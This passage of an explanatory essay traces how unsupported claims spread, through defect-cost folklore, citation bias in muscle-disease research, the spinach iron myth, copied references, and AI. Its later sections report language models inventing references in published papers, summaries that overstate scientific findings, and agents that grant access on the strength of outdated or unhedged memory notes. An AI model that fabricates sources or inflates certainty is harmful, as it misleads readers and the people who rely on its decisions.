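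The test could also have missed a smaller increase. Repair times varied so much that even a doubling could go undetected, and they do trend upward in several rows of the table. Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) reports a modest rise. Its author, Derek Jones, examined 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project and fitted repair time to the square root of the number of phases between making a mistake and finding it. On that curve, a mistake found four phases later takes about twice as long to fix as one found one phase later. In a further analysis on Shape of Code, he found that differences between developers mattered more than the delay.

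Wayne still leans towards thinking some defects cost more when found late. He cites research by Dewayne Perry in which the bugs that took six days or more to fix included bad interactions between features and poor system-wide performance. Wayne thinks teams could catch such problems more easily while settling requirements and modelling the design. If he is right, a few design mistakes could be very expensive if found late, even though the typical defect is not.

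The evidence makes a general hundredfold rule very unlikely, but ratios that large are still possible on some big or hard-to-update systems. Menzies and colleagues conclude only that nobody can assume the effect always holds.

In *Bossavit's Leprechauns book* (2018), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin objects that managers have to decide with whatever numbers they can get, and that a rough multiplier is better than none. He argues that one change in requirements plausibly forces several changes in design, each of which forces several in code. He is right that an unproven rule can be useful, but the right decision often depends on the size of the multiplier. Suppose a design review takes ten hours and catches one defect that takes an hour to fix on the spot. If the same fix would take 100 hours later, the review saves 99 hours of repair. If it would take five hours later, the review saves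 only four, so on repair time alone it isn't worth holding.

### Where programmers get their beliefs

Greg Wilson taught for more than twenty years that software defects cost more to fix the later they are found. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Wilson (2021) says he changed his mind after reading Menzies and colleagues. He then checked the four undergraduate software engineering textbooks he still owned, and all four taught that the cost rises exponentially.

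Menzies and colleagues asked software professionals to rate 11 common "laws" of their field. The respondents agreed most with the law that requirements errors are cheapest to fix early and most expensive to fix in production. Only 16 people rated it, however, so the result is weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

*Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird, 2016) reports a much larger survey of where such opinions come from. The survey went to about 2,500 engineers, testers and managers at Microsoft, and 564 responded. They rated 16 claims about software quality, then ranked what had influenced their opinions on the two they felt most strongly about. Personal experience almost always came first, followed by peers and then by mentors or managers. Research papers came fifth of six, behind trade magazines and ahead only of "other".

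Their beliefs were sometimes right. Research strongly backs the claim they supported most, that code review reduces defects. But experience also led people to opposite conclusions about similar facts. Staff on one large project tended to think that geographically scattered teams produced worse code, while staff on another tended to think the code was just as good. The records of both projects showed that scattering a team had very little effect on its code quality.

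The survey didn't ask about the cost of late defects, but experience is an especially poor guide to it. Devanbu and colleagues point out that people remember emotional events better than routine ones, and a bug that ruined a weekend is easier to recall than dozens that took ten minutes each. A developer who fixes a bug after release also never sees what the same fix would have cost during design, so experience can suggest that late bugs are painful but not how many times more they cost.

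In a comment on Bossavit's post, Jones wrote that he easily convinces people in industry that their folklore is based on dodgy data or no data. They are then visibly disappointed that he has no better number to give them.

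## Unsupported beliefs that spread through scientific citations

Unsupported claims spread through scientific citations even though most of what scientists cite is in a library, unlike the IBM notes behind the defect-cost figure, which nobody can produce. Researchers call this the *Woozle effect*, after a chapter of *Winnie-the-Pooh* in which Pooh and Piglet follow a growing number of tracks in the snow that turn out to be their own. Beverly Houghton coined the term in 1979 while criticizing claims about domestic violence. The sociologist Richard Gelles described how one researcher reports a finding, a second cites it without its qualifications, and others then cite both.

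A well-known case began with a five-sentence letter that the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed in 1980. Jane Porter and Hershel Jick had reviewed hospital records and reported that patients given narcotics in the hospital rarely became addicted. Later writers cited the letter as evidence about painkillers that people take at home, although anyone who read it could see that it covered only hospital patients. By 2017 the letter had been cited 608 times, with a noticeable increase after the painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1995.

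The original source may contain no evidence. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced a common estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover to a 1987 publication that offered no evidence for it and had not been peer reviewed. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles, and some writers had changed the number or its context.

### The amyloid claim in muscle disease

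The neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped all the citations behind a single belief about sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. At least 200 articles presented this as likely or established, and it guided research and treatment trials.

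Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, searched 766 medical articles and found 242 that discussed beta amyloid or the molecules it comes from in this disease. He collected every statement about the belief and every citation given for those statements. Of the 675 citations, 636 were supportive, 18 neutral and 21 critical. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

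To measure authority, Greenberg used a method by Jon Kleinberg that is similar to how search engines rank web pages. A paper scores high as an authority if good "hubs" cite it, and high as a hub if it cites strong authorities. A computer recalculates both scores until they stop changing. The method ignores what a paper found, so a high score indicates what a community believes, not whether the belief is true. The ten papers with the highest authority scores all supported the claim. Four contained original data, five described animal or cell models, and one was a review.

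The four data papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. None of the four gave figures for how many muscle fibres were affected, and their chemical tests could not properly distinguish beta amyloid from the protein it is cut from.

Six other papers contained data that weakened or refuted the claim. Three came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers and reported that the molecules they studied also appeared in regenerating muscle in other diseases.

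Greenberg calls ignoring such papers *citation bias*. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to original data, and the six critical ones received 6%. That is about 50 citations for each supportive paper and two for each critical one. The laboratory never cited one of its own critical papers, though it cited other original data on beta amyloid 104 times. When Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time, five of the six critical papers became authorities. This result partly follows from the simulation's design, since extra citations raise a paper's score, but it shows how much the original ranking depended on what authors had left out.

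*Amplification* means adding support for a claim by citing papers that have no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to another, grew 777-fold to 220,553. Paths multiply quickly because a new article that cites a review gains a path along every chain leading out of that review. Four reviews by one research group carried 95% of all paths, and one of them carried 63%. A reader who followed several references would therefore probably have arrived at the same few experiments.

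Greenberg uses *invention* to mean creating a fact through citation alone, either deliberately or through carelessness. Twenty-seven papers discussed whether beta amyloid builds up before other signs of the disease, and nine of their 37 citations were to papers that did not address timing. One review stated that the deposits come first, citing a paper that had said only that they "may represent early changes". Hedges can also disappear in this way when an agent's memory is consolidated. Another paper, critical of the claim, had found the molecules in only a few fibres of two patients and in none of the other three. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim, and within ten years those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

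Greenberg also requested 27 research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health and received nine. Eight contained citation bias or invention. Of the proposals' 23 citations to original data, 20 were to supportive papers, two presented a critical paper as support, and one acknowledged critical findings. One applicant wrote that the build-up was an early event, "justifying our focused investigation" of beta amyloid, but one of the two papers cited called this a hypothesis and the other said it was only likely. Since all nine proposals had won funding, Greenberg could not compare them with rejected ones to see whether the distortions had helped.

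He suggests that the belief spread as an *information cascade*, in which people see an advantage in accepting the prevailing view over their own private knowledge. Many authors may never have heard of the critical data, because no review mentioned those data. Repeating an accepted claim also makes publishing and winning grants easier.

Researchers can leave out contrary evidence without bad intent. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher recalls that her talks used to cite three twin studies showing a strong genetic component in children's language disorders. For a year or two she failed to mention a newer study with very different results, although she had worked with the people who ran it and knew the findings well.

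Greenberg did not test whether beta amyloid harms muscle, so the claim could still be true. He also studied only one belief, which he chose because it mattered to patients, so his study can't show how common the pattern is.

### Spinach and the misplaced decimal point

Few people repeated the evidence against the amyloid claim, but a correction about spinach spread widely even though it was also wrong. Generations of people believed that spinach is exceptionally rich in iron. Scientists later said that a misplaced decimal point had made its iron content look ten times too high. The anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal examined this explanation in his 2014 article "Academic Urban Legends".

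Lusk, in *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?*, quotes Rekdal's opening example, a 1995 medical article by K. Sune Larsson. Larsson blamed the spinach myth on a "malpositioned decimal point" and cited a 1981 article by the cancer researcher Terence Hamblin. Hamblin's article was an editorial on scientific fraud, published in the Christmas issue of the *British Medical Journal*, and the spinach story was its humorous opening. *Spinach in Blunderland* (Mielewczik and Moll, 2016) reports that Hamblin gave no references for the story and could not remember his source 29 years later. Larsson also misreported Hamblin's dates. He described a myth from the 1930s, but Hamblin had placed the error in the 1890s and said German chemists discovered it in the 1930s.

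Many other authors took the story from Hamblin. According to a summary of Rekdal's findings in The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), the story contained as many mistakes and unsupported statements as the belief it was meant to correct.

The criminologist Mike Sutton had already looked for the decimal error without finding it. In 2010 he concluded, also mistakenly, that Hamblin might have made it up. Sutton later found that the nutritionist Arnold Bender had told the story in a 1972 lecture and again in a 1977 letter to *The Spectator*. In the lecture Bender said only that the fame of spinach "may well have grown from a misplaced decimal point". By 1981 Hamblin was stating it as fact. Bender had traced the inflated figure to tables that Emil Wolff published in the 1870s, but those tables contain no such error, and spinach does not stand out in them.

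Sutton proposed other causes. Early chemists may have contaminated their samples, or someone may have confused fresh spinach with dried. Fresh spinach is about nine-tenths water, so that confusion alone would produce roughly a tenfold error. A passage quoted in *academic urban legends about spinach and iron* shows that Rekdal found these explanations convincing. But Mielewczik and Moll list the mix-up between fresh and dry weight as another variant of the legend, and they point out that Sutton's original search missed many German and French sources. They found iron figures for spinach in a table from 1846 and date the vegetable's reputation to the 1850s, before any of the errors that Bender and Hamblin described.

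Sutton's *The Spinach, Popeye, Iron, Decimal Error Myth is Finally Busted* calls the story of a misplaced decimal point in spinach's iron content "completely untrue". A later search of the nutrition literature found a real decimal error in a 1939 *Science* article on the iron in dried peas and beans, in the figure for butter beans. In 1940 the *Journal of Home Economics* printed a correction directly below a summary of research on oxalic acid, a substance that hinders the absorption of iron, in spinach and other vegetables. Bender, or the Dutch professor he credited with tracing the story, may have later confused the two items. This is a guess, since nothing shows that either man saw the page. If the guess is right, Sutton was correct that nobody misplaced a decimal point for spinach, but the story grew out of a real error.

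A correction is also a recorded claim, and people can repeat it as uncritically as the error it replaces. They probably feel that they are already being sceptical, so they have less reason to check it. Larsson's readers only had to open Hamblin's editorial to see that it cited no source for the story.

### How many citers read what they cite

Authors can't notice such a gap if they never open the source. The surgeon Tom Treasure and his colleagues found signs of this when they used Greenberg's method to map the references in 51 studies of patients who had surgery to remove bowel cancer that had spread to the lungs. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) reports that the only study to compare patients with and without surgery questioned the benefit and was cited just twice. Fourteen of the 51 studies cited a 1944 lecture on chest surgery that included a single case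 report. Treasure argues that no literature search would have found the lecture, so authors must have taken it from one another's reference lists. He had publicly doubted the operation since 2007, but anyone can check the count by repeating it.

In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate this kind of copying. They looked at about 4,300 citations of a 1973 physics paper. In 196 of them the volume, page or year was wrong, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people are unlikely to make the same mistake in a four-digit number by chance, so a repeated misprint suggests that one author copied another's reference.

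As a first estimate, suppose that whoever made each misprint first had the original paper in hand and that everyone who repeated it had copied. Then 45 of the 196 took the details from the original, or 23%. But people who copy can introduce new misprints too, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model. Each new citer finds the paper through an existing citation. With probability R the citer takes the details from the original, and otherwise copies them from the citation. Either way, the citer makes a new misprint with probability M. After N citations there will be about D = N × M different misprints, and the total number of misprinted citations, T, grows at the rate

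dT/dN = M + (1 − R) × (1 − M) × T/N

The first term counts new misprints and the second counts old ones that someone has copied correctly. Once the misprinted share T/N stops changing, the equation gives

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D)

For the 1973 paper, R is 0.22, or 0.17 if the share has not yet settled. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury applied the same approach to twelve famous physics papers. Their combined estimate of R was 18%, with a 95% probability that it was below 34%. They concluded that authors copy 70–90% of scientific citations from other papers.

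Simkin and Roychowdhury called everyone who copied a reference a "non-reader". Critics objected that some copiers may have read the paper. A physicist, for example, might have studied it years ago and now want only the page number. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that before the internet, copying a reference took as much effort as typing it from the original, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the misprint. They admit in *Theory of citing* (2011) that they can't rigorously prove that copiers had not read the paper, but say this is the simplest assumption.

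Their reply holds only if the reader still had the original at hand when citing it. The method estimates the share of citers who took the details from the original, and the share who had read it at some point could be much higher.

The estimate of copying itself holds up better. Some authors had repeated their own misprints, and allowing for this raised the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. Of 88 misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up, 16 came from the citation database and were not in the citing article. Chance could explain the most common misprint only if about 40% of the people who made an error of their own had made that same one. However, all twelve papers were famous, because only famous papers collect enough misprints to analyse, and physicists may cite a famous result from general knowledge more often than an ordinary one.

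Copying a reference does little harm if the paper supports the claim. According to *MyCites*, Todd and colleagues checked 306 citations in ecology to see whether the cited article supported the claim. In 7.2% of cases it did not support the claim at all, and in another 11.1% it was open to other interpretations.

### References to papers that do not exist

An author who copied a misprinted reference in 2002 was still citing a real paper, but a language model can invent a paper with a plausible title and the names of real researchers. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026) that a chatbot had added a reference to a nonexistent paper to a commentary he was polishing. He knew that chatbots do this and had checked his references, but he missed the fake one, which a journal editor caught.

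The incident led Topaz to count such references in published papers. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) defines a fabricated reference as one whose title matches no existing publication. Real references can also fail to match, for example because an author shortened the title or cited a source that databases don't cover. If one reference in 10,000 were invented and software wrongly flagged 1% of the real ones, a check of a million references would find at most 100 invented ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

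Topaz's team audited nearly 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. According to Particle.news' *Lancet Audit*, software compared the references' titles with their identifiers and then searched four databases. A language model helped distinguish fabricated references from formatting differences, and human reviewers checked its results. Topaz puts the final accuracy at 91%. If that applies to the 4,046 references the team counted as fabricated, about 360 of them may be false alarms.

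Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit that found a fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The audit probably missed many more fabricated references. According to Practical Neurology, it excluded references without PubMed identifiers and did not estimate how many fabrications it failed to detect. It also could not establish whether the fabrications came from chatbots, deliberate misconduct or companies that sell fake papers.

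In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many invented references papers contain without judging each reference individually. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers and in PubMed Central, then searched for each title in large databases and finally in Google Scholar. The share without a match was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they treated the earlier share as ordinary error and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on the biology server bioRxiv to 1.91% on the social science server SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

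This method works only if ordinary errors did not become more common for some other reason. The excess was larger in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI writing, which supports the method. But the two audits disagree sharply about PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess of 0.27% there, in papers that averaged about 51 references, or about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 57 per 10,000, even in early 2026. Because these figures differ more than twentyfold, neither is a reliable rate, though both audits found a rapid increase.

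Researchers who study language models also cite papers that don't exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

In the smaller field of computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that checking by hand reduced 464 suspicious references to 30 confirmed inventions, in 14 papers. The checkers were deliberately cautious, so some of the other 434 may also be invented. One of the 30 had a real title and the right conference but entirely wrong authors, so an audit that checks only whether titles exist would have passed it.

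### Why authors and reviewers let them through

Zhao and colleagues think authors accept a mixture of real and invented references from a model without fully checking them. In most affected papers, invented references are a small minority, so a few spot checks could easily miss them. Single authors and small teams had higher rates of invented references than large teams. More co-authors may mean more checking, but inexperience may explain part of the difference, because researchers with affected papers also tended to have published less before.

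Journal review removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Editors can also include faulty references in their own writing. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial, co-written by the editors of a higher education journal, in which at least nine of the 31 references were wrong or did not exist.

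Checking references would usually have been worthwhile. In experiments from 2023 to 2025, models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. Even at the lowest of those rates, a one-minute search that reliably exposes a fake saves time on average if a false reference would waste more than five minutes. But authors may not be the ones who lose that time. When Topaz's team did its audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted, so it was mostly readers who lost time.

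Software could do these searches when an author submits a paper, as Topaz and colleagues recommend. It would not have caught the problem with the amyloid claim, because the cited papers existed and the problem was what authors said about them or left out. Searches may also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. In their own audit, they counted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so they would have missed an invented reference that enough authors had copied.

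## How a qualified remark becomes a recorded fact

Hedges often disappear when people retell a claim. Greenberg found a review that turned one paper's "may" into a definite statement, and managers of the Columbia shuttle mission never heard the engineers' main caveat about the Crater tool. Language models now do much of this retelling when they summarize papers, rewrite reports and compress conversations into stored notes. Researchers have measured how often people and models make a claim firmer as they pass it on, and what AI agents then do with the firmer claim.

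### From journal article to newspaper

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues followed health research from the journal article through the university's press release to the newspapers. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original articles and 668 related news stories. They compared the press releases and news stories with the articles, looking for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice to readers, stronger causal claims from studies that had found only a correlation, and stronger conclusions about people from research on animals or cells.

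To compare causal claims, they rated each text's main statement on a seven-step scale. On the upper steps, from weakest to strongest, wine is "associated with" cancer, is "linked to" it, "might increase" the risk, "can increase" the risk, and "increases" the risk. A writer can move a claim up a step by changing a single word, such as "might" to "can".

| Kind of claim | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the press release did | News stories that exaggerated when the press release did not |
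|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| People inferred from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The pattern doesn't prove that press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because journalists might have exaggerated the same articles anyway. But much of the exaggeration was already in the press releases before journalists wrote anything. Scientists normally approve these texts, so many must have accepted wording firmer than their own published conclusions. They knew what their own studies had found, whereas those who repeated the amyloid claim may never have seen the contrary data.

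Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats in press releases put journalists off. Of the press releases that qualified a causal claim, 69% led to at least one news story, compared with 51% of those that didn't. Few press releases contained caveats, though, presumably because scientists and press officers fear that caveats deter journalists. Exaggeration didn't clearly increase coverage, since 57% of press releases with an exaggerated causal claim made the news, compared with 50% of the others.

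Publicity about the problem may have reduced it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of press releases that overstated a causal claim fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first study attracted wide attention. However, the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap, so the drop may be a normal fluctuation.

### People and models on the same articles

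In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten language models on 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and full medical articles. They measured the scope of a claim, not its certainty. They counted a summary as overgeneralized if it turned a result about particular patients into one about a whole category, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation.

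One trial, for example, found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

For 100 of the medical articles, the researchers also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarize new research for other experts. These summaries were about as likely to contain a broad conclusion as the articles themselves. For summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times those for the human summaries. The difference in frequency is smaller than that ratio suggests. If 30% of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' summaries would have. Journal Watch also sets a high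 standard for comparison, and press officers trying to interest journalists might have done much worse.

Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely, with odds 1.9 times those for a plain request. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's summaries of them contained 46 broad conclusions with the plain request and 87 with the request for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o's rose from 65 to 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this, and they tried only one wording of the instruction.

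They also concluded that Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts, 40 versus 20.

The models' broad claims often still contained words such as "may" and "suggests", so a summary can keep its hedging words and still drop the limits on a finding's scope. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured certainty directly in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They had five models paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, not told which text was the source, then judged whether the source or the rewrite expressed more certainty. In a check with 129 people, this model's judgments matched the average human view better than a typical individual's did, although people often disagreed with one another.

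Simple paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific findings, depending on the model. When asked for a version suitable for *The New York Times*, the models changed the certainty of 44% to 75%. Human-written news reports of the same findings changed it in 24% of cases, but this is only a rough comparison because journalists may have had other information and other aims. Most of the models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. In one example, a radiologist had listed lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and the model's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease.

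Repeated rewriting can make more statements sound more certain than they originally did. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one round of paraphrasing and 40% after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. The larger Claude Opus 4.7 still changed the certainty of 56% of findings when rewriting them as news, compared with 75% for Haiku.

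Telling models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty reduced changes in news rewriting only from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but many individual sentences were still wrong. When model output was set to be least random, Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty. A setting that helps keep a claim from being broadened may therefore not help preserve its hedges.

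People and models may prefer different writing. According to *Generics in science communication* (2026), people clearly disliked unqualified generalizations in science reporting, but ChatGPT-5 preferred them. Models may also start from a text that already states the result too strongly. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section.

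### What memory software stored about Alice

Consolidation in agent memory is the same kind of rewriting, and products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model for it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested what happens to a remark about a fictional employee called Alice. Kwon, an independent researcher, worked alone and built a few scenarios by hand, so the results show how the failure can happen but not how common it is.

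In the scenarios where nobody intends to deceive, someone correctly mentions early in a session that Alice has become an administrator. The conversation moves on to other subjects, and Alice later becomes a viewer again, the lowest of four access levels (viewer, editor, administrator and owner). In some scenarios someone mentions the demotion before the session ends, while in others it comes up only in a session that the software is never given.

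When the session didn't include the correction, mem0 stored that Alice "was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026" and now handled software releases. LangMem stored that she had been promoted "last week". When the session included the correction, mem0 recorded that the company had rolled back the promotion, and LangMem recorded her role as viewer.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read the stored note and decided on requests from Alice. It could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if it could not reliably determine her clearance. Each condition had four sessions of four requests. Without the correction, the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with mem0's notes and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem's, but it wrongly granted none with the correction.

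The exact percentages depend largely on which requests Kwon included. In a related test covering every access level, agents that read a note stating flatly that Alice was an administrator acted as if it were true. They granted all the requests that an editor or administrator could make and refused only those reserved for owners.

The date in mem0's note could have prompted the agent to ask whether anything had changed since June. LangMem's "last week" was less useful, because someone reading it months later can't tell which week it means.

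These sessions test the effect of outdated records more than the effect of lost hedges. Kwon calls the original remarks hedged, but the samples printed in the paper, such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", are casual and contain no hedging word like "probably" for the software to remove. A word-for-word record of a real promotion would also have gone out of date, and Kwon didn't run these sessions with software that keeps the original words, so the 69% and 75% don't measure how much harm the rewriting added.

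Other tests do show consolidation removing doubt. Kwon gave hedged remarks about twelve people to Zep, a product that stores facts as a network and tries to reconcile new facts with old ones. Zep never recorded "probably an admin" as a definite fact. But it recorded a promotion introduced with "rumor has it" as definite for 11 of the 12 people, and whenever a claim was attributed to someone, Zep dropped the attribution.

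Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, ran a much larger test with models current in July 2026, for which they wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a fact or a decision. In the other, the same statement comes only from a tool, an outside document or the AI assistant, and the user never adopts it. Memory software can reduce both to the same note, such as "The user lives in Seattle".

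The researchers tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from real products, with each of seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the software stored at least some claims as if they had more authority than their source gave them. The other avoided this error only because it stored none of the claims that users had not made themselves. On average, the software left out 74% of the claims that users had not made themselves, stored 18% with too much authority, and stored 8% with their status intact. It therefore overstated the authority of more than two-thirds of those it stored.

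### Wording counted for more than source

When software consolidates a remark, the hedge and the name of the speaker may disappear together. To find out which loss matters more, Kwon wrote the notes directly instead of letting software produce them. Each note claimed that Alice was an administrator when she was really a viewer. Five models then decided on 72 requests for each wording. The table shows the share they wrongly granted:

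| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, credited to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, credited to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
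| Credited to a user who "thinks" so | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded "but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Given the mix of requests, any agent that fully believes the note scores 81%. The repeated 81s therefore show that all five models accepted the flat statement, but they are not precise measurements of each model. Changing "is" to "probably" made a large difference for every model, while crediting the statement to a user, who might have been mistaken, made a real difference only for Haiku.

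When Alice was an administrator but a note stated without qualification that she was a viewer, all three models in that test denied requests she was entitled to make. The agents' mistakes therefore didn't come only from a tendency to say yes.

In another task, agents approved expenses against a budget that the note overstated. Attributing the figure to someone again had no effect, and hedging it helped less than in the earlier task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly approved 38% of requests when the note stated the budget flatly and 33% when it said the figure was "probably" right. Errors fell close to zero on all five models only when the note said that nobody had ever reconciled the figure.

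An agent may have been right to trust a note that contained no qualification. It had no other information about Alice's clearance, and many organizations would want it to act on what they had stored. Kwon accepts this and counts the grants as errors solely to learn what the agents respond to. More troublingly, most models treated a user's word like an official record, which a careful employee would not do.

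Some hedges also had much less effect than others. "Reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 each granted 19 requests based on that wording, and neither acknowledged the doubt in any of its written explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also granted 19, although it acknowledged the doubt in 18 of its explanations.

Three of the five models date from 2024, and newer ones seem to respond better to doubt, though not always. When the note was worded as hearsay, with phrases such as "rumor has it" or "reportedly", GPT-5.4 wrongly granted 5% of requests, compared with 54% for GPT-4o mini. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini still wrongly granted 41%.

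The source also had some effect on the newer models that Zhan and colleagues tested. When notes left it out, agents acted on 50.3% of the claims the user had not authorized and 49.4% of those the user had, so they effectively could not tell the two apart. When notes named the source, these figures were 40.5% and 53.6%. This larger test suggests that attribution has a modest benefit, whereas Kwon's results make it look almost useless.

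### Why a general warning fails

Kwon tested two warnings meant to keep agents from believing their notes too readily. The milder one was a label stating that someone had recorded the information earlier and that nobody had verified it. The stronger one was an instruction that called the information unreliable and told the agent to escalate any decision that depended on it.

When the notes were wrong, the label reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong grants from 77% to 18%, but GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 made as many wrong grants as before. The instruction reduced wrong grants to zero on all five models. But when Kwon repeated the test with correct notes, the same instruction made every model escalate every request, so it had prevented errors only by keeping the models from deciding any requests themselves.

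An agent that followed the instruction had to send every decision to a person, because the note was its only information about Alice's clearance and the warning didn't identify which notes were wrong. If 5 of 100 stored clearances were out of date, the agent would send all 100 to a person to catch those five. That might be sensible for the keys to a payroll system, but for most requests the checking would be more trouble than the errors it prevents.

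Zhan and colleagues found the same problem with a general warning that memory might be distorted. The warning cut unauthorized actions from 50.3% to 26.2%, but also cut authorized ones from 49.4% to 26.1%. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how stored memories mislead agents, prompting agents to reconsider by asking "Are you sure?" lowered average performance in all four memory set-ups, by 10% to 28%.

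Labels on individual notes work better because they give the agent information about each one. Zhan and colleagues labeled each note to show whether the user had authorized the claim or it had come from an assistant or a tool. With correct labels, agents acted on only 5.8% of unauthorized claims but on 53.9% of authorized ones. In a full run, a language model identified the message each note came from, and a fixed rule assigned a label based on that message's source. Wrong actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while correct actions went from 139 to 140. However, the conversations clearly marked who had supplied each message, and old wiki pages often don't show who supplied their content.

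### What a second source adds

Even a correctly labelled note can be out of date, so an agent may need another source. In another test, Kwon gave agents both the stored note and access to a staff directory, and told them to compare the two. The note listed Alice as an administrator, but the directory listed her as a viewer. All three models in this small test followed the directory and made every decision correctly, without escalating any. When the note and the directory agreed, the models granted the requests she was entitled to make.

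Unlike the warning, the directory gave the agents a reason to accept or reject this particular note. According to Kwon, agents followed the directory even without a warning about the note, so the improvement came from the extra source, not from telling them to be suspicious.

This was an easy version of the problem because the directory was always right and the instructions called it authoritative. In a real organization, a second document may be as old as the first, or copied from it.

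*MemSyco-Bench* reports less encouraging results for agents that had to weigh evidence against a conflicting memory. Agents using mem0 answered correctly 70% of the time when it retrieved only the evidence, 36% when it retrieved both, and 6% when it retrieved only the memory. Each group contained different questions, so some of the gap may reflect their difficulty. Still, retrieving evidence alongside a wrong memory seems to help much less than giving the agent a source it has good reason to prefer.

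### Keeping the doubt in the record

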